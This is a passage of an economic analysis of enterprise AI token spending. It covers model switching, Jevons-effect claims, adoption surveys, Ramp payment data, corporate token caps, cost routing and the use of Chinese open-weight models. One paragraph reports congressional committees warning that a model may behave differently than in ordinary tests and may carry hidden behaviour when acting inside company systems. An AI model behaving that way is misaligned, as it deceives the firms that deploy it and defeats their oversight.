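Customers also switch when a better model comes out, even if prices don't change. Demirer and colleagues plotted daily use for 20 days before and after several launches in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed.

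Two cheap, fast models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, grew quickly without visibly reducing the use of other leading models. Grok Code Fast 1 was free in a popular coding app, and its launch was the only one in the study to raise OpenRouter's total token use clearly above its trend. This is some of the best evidence that very low prices create new use rather than just shifting it between models. However, other events in the same weeks could have contributed to the rise, and free tokens add nothing to spending.

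Over longer periods, customers are less loyal to a company than the Claude launch suggests. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed models on OpenRouter from 2024 to October 2026. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its initial growth, and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, or two-thirds under a different definition of a leading model. The same company's later models took between a tenth and a third. These findings are compatible with those of Demirer and colleagues if customers first upgrade to the same company's next model and later switch to a competitor, which a 20-day window would miss.

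Zhang and colleagues attribute almost none of the lost share to price competition. Customers may still care about prices. Sellers rarely change the price of an existing model, so price changes could explain little of the loss, and a competitor's new model may attract customers partly because it is cheap for its ability. Share also fell within individual applications, so the loss came from existing customers switching models rather than from new customers with different tastes.

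The speed of switching depends on the work. In programming, a leading model's share of tokens halved in nine weeks. In role-play, where people use a model to act out a character, the same drop took seven months, and in translation the share did not decline. Unlike programmers, translation customers evidently have little to gain from each new model. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies, which are mostly absent from OpenRouter, to switch more slowly than its customers.

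Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of customers who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. Customers who started later left faster. The researchers suggest that when a model is the first to solve a firm's problem, the firm builds its software around that model and has less reason to leave. But their measure counts any use, so it includes firms that have moved nearly all their work elsewhere.

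Most firms relied on one model, although using several should make switching easier. In Microsoft Azure data studied by Demirer and colleagues, the share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly over 50% in mid-2025. Most firms that used two or more models still sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mainly trying out alternatives. A substantial minority sent at least 15% of their tokens to a second model, which suggests regular use. Azure offered few popular models besides OpenAI's at the time, so firms may also have used other models elsewhere.

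Lisk found that open-weight models competed on price mostly with each other, as did closed models. When a product's price rose by 10%, use of a competing product in the same group rose by about 1.3% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for one in the other group. Lisk's data ended in February 2026, and open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens has risen sharply since then. The two groups may now compete more on price, but the rise could also come from new work that started on open-weight models.

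### Whether cheaper tokens have raised total spending

Switching between sellers cancels out across the market, so the usual argument for a Jevons effect relies on market totals. Bain's consulting brief *How Token Economics Will Change Opex* reports that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while token use "grew by 4.5 times". Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, gives the increase as 450%, which would strictly mean 5.5 times as many tokens. If Bain's wording means that use rose to 4.5 times its earlier level, spending rose 2.25-fold, and the formula at the start of this section gives an elasticity of 2.2.

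But that calculation attributes all of the growth to lower prices. It gives a figure above one whenever spending rises as prices fall, whatever the reason. Bain itself lists three reasons why bills stay high. Customers upgrade to the newest model instead of keeping the old one and saving money. Agents use more tokens for each request as they take on harder work. And teams that see what agents can do find more work for them. All three might have happened even if prices had stayed the same, although lower prices probably encouraged the last.

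The estimate changes quickly once some of the growth has other causes:

| Growth in token use if prices had not changed | Further growth due to lower prices | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5-fold | 2.2 |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.6 |
| 2.25-fold | 2-fold | 1.0 |
| 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.6 |

Spending rises 2.25-fold in every row. If better models and agents alone would have raised token use at least 2.25-fold, Bain's figures do not imply a Jevons effect. Growth of that size is plausible, since weekly token use in Lisk's data tripled in six months, from 3.2 to 9.9 trillion, while the prices of individual models barely changed. Some of that growth came from new models and probably from new OpenRouter customers, but price cuts on existing models can't have caused much of it.

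Supporters of the Jevons argument could reply that a better model at the same price is a price cut, just as a more efficient steam engine made power cheaper even when coal did not get cheaper. By this reasoning, the relevant price is the cost of a given piece of work, and some of the growth in the first column belongs in the second. This is a fair point about firms that already used AI for a task and now do more of it. It is less convincing when a new model can do something no earlier model could do, because there is no old price to compare with. Programming agents have created demand in both ways, and total token counts don't show how much came from each.

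Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called the rise in AI spending "Jevons paradox in action", Rogelberg reports. The evidence was that token prices had fallen by more than 90% since 2023 and spending had doubled since late 2025, according to an index from Silicon Data. These figures cover different periods. OpenAI doubled the list price of its leading model during the months when spending doubled, so at least some of the increase in spending happened while prices were rising.

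Existing estimates come from single sellers and mostly cover days or weeks. Based on them, the market's short-run elasticity is likely below one, so a sudden price cut across the industry would probably reduce total spending at first. How much firms would expand their use after that is still unknown. A better test would give a random group of firms a lasting discount on every model and compare their total AI spending with other firms' after a year or two.

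## How many businesses use AI, and how much they spend

Total business spending on AI equals the number of firms that pay for it multiplied by what the average one pays. Researchers disagree about both. For the end of 2025, three American surveys put AI adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared them for the Federal Reserve:

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure measures | Late 2025 |
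|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (US Census Bureau) | One respondent per firm | Share of firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey (academic economists) | Workers | Share of workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | Senior executives | Share of workers employed by firms that use AI | 78% |

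### Why the surveys disagree

In the United States, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ 27% of workers, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9% and employ 56%. The Census Bureau gives each firm equal weight, so a bakery with three employees counts as much as a supermarket chain. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by employment, which gives a higher figure because large firms use AI more. Allen thinks such differences in sampling and in what each survey counts are probably the main reason for the gap.

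Weighting by employment accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census Bureau's figure and the Atlanta Fed's. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Census economists, reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when the same answers are weighted by employment.

The rest must come from who answers and what they count as use. Executives may know more about their firm's AI projects than the person who fills in a government form, but they may also feel pressure to report some. About a tenth of Census respondents answered "do not know", but even if all their firms used AI, the unweighted rate would be below 30%. Only around 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted for its special AI questions replied, according to the Census study (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). If AI users were more or less willing to reply than other firms, the result would be biased,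 and weighting by size couldn't correct it.

The workers' answers suggest that the Census figure is too low. If 41% of workers use generative AI for their jobs, the firms where someone uses it should employ at least 41% of workers, and many more unless everyone in them uses it. The Census figure is 32%. The comparison isn't exact, because the worker survey includes government employees and asks "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). But 35% of workers had used it in the previous week, which is still above 32%. Some Census respondents apparently don't count what employees do with a chatbot as use by the business. When the Census Bureau asked separately about workers' tasks, the employment-weighted figure rose to 41%.

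### The changing Census question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions". The adoption rate was just under 10% in September and 17.3% in the first survey with the new wording.

In interviews that the Census Bureau held before it changed the wording, some respondents thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as producing goods or services. Others first answered no, then described using AI for hiring or accounting. Ramp, which had criticised the old wording for almost a year, quotes these findings in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The rate for manufacturers rose the most in relative terms, from about 5% to 12%, presumably because they used AI in the office rather than on the production line.

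Because of the change, figures from before and after November 2025 don't form one series. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart, based on the old series, that appeared to show adoption falling at large companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart and found that, under the new question, the rate for firms with at least 250 employees had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

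The survey's wording changed again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. So far the new name seems to have made little difference. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives a national rate of 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

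The worker survey has moved less steadily. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. By August it had fallen to 40.5%, according to Harvard's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Summer holidays or sampling error could explain some of the fall. The Atlanta Fed's researchers have not published a newer adoption rate than their 78%, and in March 2026 they asked about spending instead.

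### Other countries

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8% in 2023. Denmark had the highest rate, at 42%. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. Leaving them out of the American rate would probably raise it only slightly, because the smallest American firms use AI about as much as those with 20 to 49 employees. The official American and European rates for late 2025 were therefore close, although the survey questions differed.

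Surveys of executives give much higher figures abroad too. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The 78% figure for the United States comes from the same study, so the average for the other three countries must be below 69%. The highest figures come from surveys with many large companies. The consultancy McKinsey found in 2026 that nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI, but 36% of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

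### What Ramp's payment data cover

Payment records don't depend on how people interpret a survey question. Ramp processes card payments, invoices and bank transfers for its customers and can read the individual lines on their bills. It counts a firm as an AI adopter in any month the firm pays for an AI product or service. Ramp's index covered more than 50,000 American firms in the spring of 2026 and now covers more than 85,000.

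The method misses free tools and subscriptions that employees buy with their own money. It also undercounts Google's Gemini, which many firms get as part of their office software. A firm that buys Claude through its Amazon cloud account pays Amazon, so Ramp can identify the purchase only if the bill itemises it. The method can also overstate adoption, because it counts a whole firm as an adopter if one employee puts a $20 subscription on a company card.

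Ramp's customers also tend to be larger than other firms, and Ramp describes them as growing faster and being more open to technology than the average business. Less than a tenth are software startups, though, and the rest include dentists, schools and churches. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses Ramp's data to report that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, but the figure applies only to Ramp's customers.

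In September 2026, 55.9% of Ramp's customers paid for AI, while the Census figure for firms using AI was about 24%. Firms can use AI without paying for it, so the share that pays should be lower than the share that uses it, but it is more than twice as high. Firm size can't explain the gap, because Ramp finds that 50% of its small customers pay for AI. Either Ramp's customers use AI more than other firms of the same size, or many Census respondents don't report AI that their firms pay for, and probably both are true.

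The index is more useful for following changes than for estimating a national rate. In April 2026, 50.6% of the firms in it paid for AI, according to VentureBeat (2026). Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time that month, with 34.4% of firms paying Anthropic and 32.3% paying OpenAI. A year earlier, fewer than 8% paid Anthropic. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that its large corporate deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card", as Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* reported. The criticism is only partly fair, because many of the largest companies don't use Ramp, but invoices make up most of the payments Ramp processes.

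Ramp later changed its method to capture more of what firms pay OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first release after the change, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, OpenAI's share was 39.5%. Ramp described that as almost unchanged from the previous month, so most of the seven-point increase since April's figure came from the new method. Anthropic's share was 41%, up 2.5 points in a month, which implies that it had been about a point behind OpenAI a month earlier. In the revised data, Anthropic therefore took the lead in May at the earliest.

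*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) has the newest figures, for October 2026. It puts overall adoption among Ramp's customers at 56.8%, Anthropic's share at 44.8% and OpenAI's at 40.6%. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, listed as xAI in earlier releases, rose 2.2 points in a month to 6.3%.

### How unevenly firms spend

Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* (2026) reports that the median firm's token bill for April 2026 was $2,246 and the mean was $140,842. A mean 63 times the median implies that a few firms spend enormous amounts. Ramp also gives the share of firms above certain levels of spending, which is enough to work out how much the largest spenders must account for. The last column multiplies the share of firms in each band by the most that a firm in that band could spend:

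| Monthly spending | Share of firms | Largest possible contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 42% | $420 |
| $1,000–10,000 | 27% | $2,700 |
| $10,000–50,000 | 18% | $9,000 |
| $50,000–100,000 | 4% | $4,000 |
| $100,000–500,000 | 7% | $35,000 |
| Over $500,000 | 2% | No upper limit |

The first five bands contribute at most $51,120 to the mean of $140,842. The 2% of firms in the last band must account for the remaining $89,722 or more, which is at least 64% of all spending and an average bill of at least about $4.5 million a month. Their true share is higher, because most firms spend less than the top of their band. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from business customers. These businesses are mostly technology, finance and technical services companies with venture capital backing, so a drop in venture funding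 could hurt many of them at once.

Spending per employee is just as uneven. Among firms that pay for AI, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October 2026, less than the price of one standard ChatGPT Business seat. In the top 10% of firms, the median was $801, and in the top 1% it was $10,200. Ramp's definition of AI spending includes renting chips in the cloud, TechInformed reports. A ten-person startup that sells an AI product could therefore easily be in the top 1% because of its customers' use of AI rather than its staff's.

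The figure for the top 1% is also unstable, because it depends on relatively few firms and some payments reach Ramp's records late. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* first put it at $7,400 for July 2026. A month later, Ramp raised the July figure to $7,976 and reported a fall of 9.7% to $7,205 in August. It suggested cheaper tokens, cheaper models and engineers' summer holidays as causes, but warned that the numbers could change. It has since raised the August figure to $8,568. Unless the July figure has also risen, spending in the top 1% grew by about 7% in August.

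Executives' estimates show a similar spread. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of American executives about annual AI spending, including software, hardware, training and IT support. The average was $1,358 per employee for 2025 and $2,068 for 2026, but more than half the firms expected to spend $200 or less per employee in 2026. That is under $17 a month, close to Ramp's median, although Ramp counts only payments to AI sellers and leaves out firms that spend nothing.

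Barrero and colleagues estimate that private firms will spend $280 billion on AI in 2026. They multiplied average spending per employee by the number of private employees, after capping the largest 1% of answers at the 99th percentile. Without the cap, the average would be $3,108 per employee and the total about $420 billion, so a third of the uncapped estimate depends on whether a handful of executives answered accurately.

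### Adoption without intensity, and the reverse

AI use can grow fast even when the adoption rate is flat. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reported that adoption had stalled at 45% in November 2025 and asked whether the bubble was popping. In the half-year around that month, weekly token use on OpenRouter tripled. OpenRouter's customers are not Ramp's, but Ramp's own data show the same pattern over a longer period. Its customers' monthly AI spending quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026, according to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026), while the share of firms paying for AI rose from 35% to 50.4% in the year to March 2026. Spending per paying firm would have nearly tripled if the number of firms in the data had stayed the same, but some of the growth may come from new Ramp customers.

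Adoption can also rise without a matching rise in use. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's customers rose by half in October, but its share of token spending fell from 2.5% to 2.2% between late September and late October. The token figures come from a smaller group of firms that let Ramp track their usage, so the comparison is rough. Many of the new customers may have bought little more than a subscription or two. Nationally, the Census adoption rate rose by two to three percentage points between May and August 2026, while the share of work hours in which people used generative AI fell from 6.3% to 5.3%.

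Adoption can be high even when most people use AI lightly. In the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. A February 2026 Gallup poll found that half of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 13% used it daily, according to VentureBeat.

### Sectors, firm sizes and what holds firms back

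Both the Census data and Ramp's show large differences between sectors. The Census rates below are from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), except the health care rate, which is from Kent Applied's compilation.

| Sector | Firms that use AI (Census, spring 2026) | Ramp customers that pay for AI (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including software and publishing | 39.7% | 79.9% |
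| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 73.7% |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9% | 42.5% |
| Retail | about 14% | 49.9% |
| All firms | 19.8% | 55.9% |

Information and finance lead on both measures. Health care is slightly above average in the Census data but far below average in Ramp's. This may be because doctors' offices often get AI through their medical records software. The Census question covers this use, but Ramp may not recognise it. Nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. Manufacturing is above average in Ramp's data, at 60.9%, but lags in the Census data, so the manufacturers that choose Ramp are probably unusual.

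AI spending differs more between sectors than adoption does. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee on AI in 2026, almost four times as much as manufacturers, according to Barrero and colleagues. This is partly because programmers use so many tokens. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

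Adoption varies less by firm size than by sector. In Willison's chart of Census data, adoption in October 2026 was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, 27.9% among those with 50 to 99, 23.3% among those with one to four, and lowest, at 21.1%, among those with five to nine. Allen points out that a large firm is more likely to answer yes because it has more people. If each worker had an independent 2% chance of using AI, 8% of four-person firms would have at least one user, compared with 99% of 250-person firms. The increase in the Census data is much smaller, which again suggests that respondents at large firms don't count every employee who uses a chatbot.

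Price probably does not keep most firms from trying AI, since free versions exist and the median paying firm spends little. Further price cuts may therefore increase use among existing customers more than they attract new ones. Price does seem to limit what heavy users buy. In its first month, Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, accounted for only 6% of the Anthropic tokens that firms on Ramp bought. Ramp took this as a sign that firms had reached the most they would pay for a better model, but large firms often need more than a month to test and approve a new model.

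Current AI also has few obvious uses in many kinds of work. Among firms that have adopted it, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT, while the fewest use it in production, distribution and sourcing. Of these adopters, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions.

But the nature of the work can't fully explain differences in AI use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in most occupations and tasks, some workers use generative AI, but fewer than half. People with very similar jobs make different choices, so habits, training and employers' rules probably matter too. Kristina McElheran, whose earlier research on AI adoption was described by MIT Sloan, argues that inertia and adjustment costs may be the biggest barriers, as they were with word processors and the internet. A firm that changes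 one part of how it works often has to change the parts that depend on it. Most firms don't seem to have made these changes yet. In the Gallup survey, only about one in ten employees at organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

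## How companies control what they spend on tokens

In early 2026, several large technology companies were still encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice the industry calls "tokenmaxxing". By the summer, many of them were setting limits. That spring, Anthropic had been moving large customers from flat fees to charging by usage, and OpenAI had doubled the price of its leading model, so heavy use now raised companies' bills.

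### From leaderboards to limits

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which tracked token use across the company's roughly 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reported in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user averaged 281 billion. Munis estimates that the top user's tokens could have cost over $1.4 million, assuming the full input price of $5 per million tokens. If 99% were cache reads at a tenth of that price, as at the coding firm described earlier, the input would have cost closer to $150,000. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it.

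Some executives wanted staff to use even more tokens. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that produce tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". If so, the tokens are worth the money, because they roughly double the engineer's cost and increase his output at least fivefold. But the company's other engineers may not gain as much from the same budget.

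Uber ranked its teams by AI use and spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Angelo's *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (2026). When asked whether customers were getting more useful features as a result, its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said "that link is not there yet". Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). That still allows a lot of work, since Willison (2026), who uses about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of two suppliers, would stay within the limit.

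Pandey (2026), in *Apple tightens the purse strings on employee AI use*, reported that Apple cut the daily AI spending limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October. Tilo (2026), in *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*, reported that many groups outside engineering already had a $100 limit and that Apple plans to go as low as $25 for some teams. Over 21 working days, $200 a day comes to $4,200, so the reduced limit is still almost three times what Uber allows for one tool.

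Tilo also reports that Microsoft cut its spending on Claude by more than a third, from a projected bill of over $1 billion a year. Microsoft was moving engineers to its own GitHub Copilot at the time, so some of that use probably continued elsewhere. Reports that Accenture had capped Claude at $29 per employee per month were also misleading. Waterschoot (2026) explains in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* that the consulting firm pays that amount centrally and charges authorised spending above it to project budgets.

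### Why rankings spoil the measure

Token counts are a reasonable guide to how much people use AI when nobody is trying to raise them. When a company ranks staff by token use, the easiest way to climb is to use more tokens without doing more work. Some Meta employees left agents running for hours to increase their totals, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. At Amazon, employees reportedly ran agents on trivial tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank. Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees suspected that managers were watching it anyway.

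A ranking can also reward bad habits in people who aren't cheating. The 40-step agent task priced earlier uses about 2 million tokens, so a programmer who does two such tasks in separate sessions uses about 4 million. If the programmer does both in one 80-step session, the agent rereads the first task throughout the second, which brings the total to 6.4 million and raises the programmer's score by 60% for the same work.

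Amazon closed Kirorank in May. In October it published a memo in which senior engineer Terk Terkowitz called token counts a "deeply flawed" way to gauge productivity (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Terkowitz still thinks that usage figures "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and suggests that managers check whether their heaviest users also produce more. These statements can both be true, but the memo also allows employees and managers to consider usage figures when thinking about careers, which could bring back the incentive that made them unreliable.

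The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that most people don't change how they work without a push. A leaderboard may therefore help a company get its staff to try AI, but the company can't then use the token count as evidence that they found it useful.

### Limits on people and agents

A budget per person is the simplest control, and it can save a lot where a few people do most of the spending. Suppose 90 engineers each use $300 worth of tokens a month and ten each use $5,000. A limit of $1,500 per person cuts the total from $77,000 to $42,000, or 45%, and affects only those ten. Whether this is a good idea depends on whether their agents were stuck in loops or they were working on the hardest problems. A uniform limit treats both cases the same, and exceptions take time. At Apple, employees who need more have to ask senior leadership.

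Amazon's cloud division, AWS, now lets companies set different dollar limits for different users and groups, such as higher limits for research staff than for accountants. Administrators can block further spending when someone reaches the limit, according to Kelly (2026) in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*.

Agents need their own spending limits because they can keep running up charges when nobody is watching. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a Claude job that ran 860% over budget and failed. Nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). The budget must have been around $200,000, so an automatic stop at twice that amount would have saved about $1.4 million.

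On average, stopping long runs probably reduces quality only slightly. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, success levelled off after the second-cheapest run, and the expensive runs often repeated the same steps. But some long runs succeed, and a firm that stops one has already paid for most of the work. A limit that pauses the agent so a person can review the run is safer than one that ends the job, though the review takes the person's time.

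### Cheaper models for easy requests

Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Suppose a cheap model can handle 70% of requests and costs a quarter as much per request as an expensive one, roughly the gap in list price between GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Compared with sending every request to the expensive model, a router that always chose correctly would cut the bill by 0.7 × 75%, or about 53%.

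No router knows in advance which requests are easy. A cascade avoids guessing by trying the cheap model first and repeating the request on the expensive one if the answer fails a check. If c is the price of a cheap attempt, C the price of an expensive one and p the share of requests that the cheap model handles, then

average cost = c + (1 − p) × C

With the same numbers, the cascade costs 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 of the original amount, a saving of 45%. It saves money whenever p is greater than c/C, which is 25% here. However, 30% of requests take longer because two models have to answer them.

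Researchers have measured larger savings. Storment cites FrugalGPT, a cascade that cut costs by up to 98% compared with using GPT-4 for everything, and RouteLLM, a router that cut them by more than 85% on standard benchmarks. The methods' inventors reported these best cases in 2024 or earlier. AT&T's savings from routing are closer to the example above, at up to 56% on advanced tasks, according to Blake (2026), in *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*.

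The check in a cascade will sometimes accept a bad answer. If routing saves one cent per request and a mistake costs the firm a dollar, one extra mistake per hundred requests cancels the saving.

Routing can also raise costs if it switches models partway through an agent's task. A cache works only for the model that filled it, so the new model has to read the whole history at full price. At the last step of the 40-step task, staying with Astra costs about 6 cents, because nearly all of the history is in the cache. Moving that step to Sol costs 16 cents, even though Sol's list price is a quarter of Astra's. Routers therefore work best on separate requests, or when they choose a model once at the start of a task.

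### Caching and shorter context

Ordinary caching saves the most for the least sacrifice, because it can remove most of an agent's input bill without making the answers worse, as long as the start of each prompt stays unchanged. Storment also recommends semantic caching, in which the firm's software stores whole answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. This avoids calling the model, but similar questions can have different answers. For example, a shop's stored reply about returning shoes may be wrong for shoes bought in a sale.

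Firms can also send the model less text. Storment collects several examples:

| Method | Reported cut in tokens | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only relevant sentences from retrieved documents | 70–80% | Zilliz, which makes the filter |
| Querying medical records with code instead of pasting them in | 92% | Flexpa, a health data company |
| Letting an agent write code that calls tools, for a calendar task | 81% | Cloudflare, an internet services company |
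| The same method, for moving data between two office programs | 98.7% | Anthropic |

All of these figures come from companies describing their own methods on tasks they chose. The figures are also for savings in tokens, not dollars. For agents, most of the removed text would have been cheap cache reads, so the percentage saved in dollars is smaller than the percentage saved in tokens.

At GPT-5.5's prices, the 40-step task costs $1.94 with caching. If the firm halves what the tools return at each step, the agent uses about 20% fewer tokens and the cost falls by 15%, to $1.66. But the agent may then need extra steps to find the missing information, as in the experiment mentioned earlier, and six extra steps would cancel the saving.

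### The move to Chinese open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models cost 60 to 90% less than the leading American ones, according to OpenRouter analysts cited by Fortune (2026) in August. At the time, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was a much more capable model, so the price gap overstates DeepSeek's advantage. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10, so firms that want a cheap model no longer have to choose a Chinese one.

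Chinese models' share of the tokens American companies used through OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to at least 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, takes these figures from a CNBC investigation published in July. They overstate the shift in spending, because if Chinese tokens cost 80% less than the others, 46% of tokens would account for only about 15% of spending. OpenRouter's customers also shop around more than most firms do.

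Spending data can also understate how much companies use AI. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything. A record of payments to AI companies would therefore miss this use.

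The committees accept that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. They object mainly on security grounds. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees also warn that a model may behave differently from how it does in ordinary tests, and that other developers can adapt and rename it until nobody knows where it came from. Their recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open-weight alternatives (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

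The committees acknowledge that running a Chinese model in the United States largely addresses the risk that user data goes straight to China. It does not address hidden behaviour, which matters most where a model can act on its own inside a company's systems. The argument about dependence is weaker, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if China stops releasing new ones. DoorDash estimates that replacing one model would take six months, but that model is part of a larger system, and replacing an American model in the same position could take just as long.

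Companies that run open-weight models themselves also need engineers and chips. A rented chip that is busy only half the time costs twice as much per token as one that is always busy, so self-hosting suits companies with steady, heavy use. Others can pay a provider by the token to use the same models.

### Software, cost of sales or labour

Where token spending appears in a company's accounts depends on how the tokens are used. When staff use a chatbot or coding tool, the company usually records the cost as software or another operating expense. When tokens power a product it sells, such as an automated assistant, they are part of the cost of sales. Suppose a software company has $10 million in revenue, $2 million in other costs of sales and a $1 million token bill. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of sales, is 80% if it records the token bill as an operating expense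 and 70% if it records it as a cost of sales. Its operating profit is the same either way. Anyone comparing the gross margins of two AI companies therefore needs to know how each records its token costs.

Storment writes that AI costs are often scattered across cloud bills, software renewals and consultants' fees, so no single budget line shows the total. According to Oman Observer, companies first paid for AI with spare money in their budgets, then by cutting software licences and outside services such as copywriting. Some are now considering whether to put tokens in the labour budget, where a manager could choose between hiring someone and buying more AI.

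That choice depends on what the employee's time costs. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Is Being Measured in Tokens, but the Metric Falls Short* gives the example of an agent that uses $4 worth of tokens to save a customer service worker 15 minutes, and concludes that the firm loses money. This is true only if the worker costs the firm less than $16 an hour, including benefits.

Elisity, the cybersecurity company with the flat-rate plan, treats AI as labour in a measure it calls "bionic head count". It divides AI spending by the average cost of an employee to get a number of virtual employees, then divides revenue by the total of human and virtual ones:

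revenue per head = revenue / (employees + AI spending / average cost of an employee)

A firm with 100 employees who cost $200,000 each and revenue of $30 million brings in $300,000 per employee. If it spends $1 million on AI, that counts as five virtual employees, and revenue per employee falls to $30 million / 105, or about $286,000. To get back to $300,000, the firm needs $1.5 million more in revenue. This is a stricter test than breaking even on the tokens, which makes the measure useful for a company worried about shrinking margins.

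But the measure counts AI by its cost rather than by the work it does. An agent that does three people's work for $2,000 a year counts as a hundredth of an employee. If the supplier moved the firm to metered billing and its token bill quadrupled, the firm would count 20 virtual employees instead of five, and revenue per head would fall to $250,000 with no change in the work. The measure also leaves out the time staff spend checking the agents' output, except where it affects revenue or hiring. And revenue can rise because of a new product or a competitor's failure, so higher revenue per head doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

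### The Tokenomics Foundation

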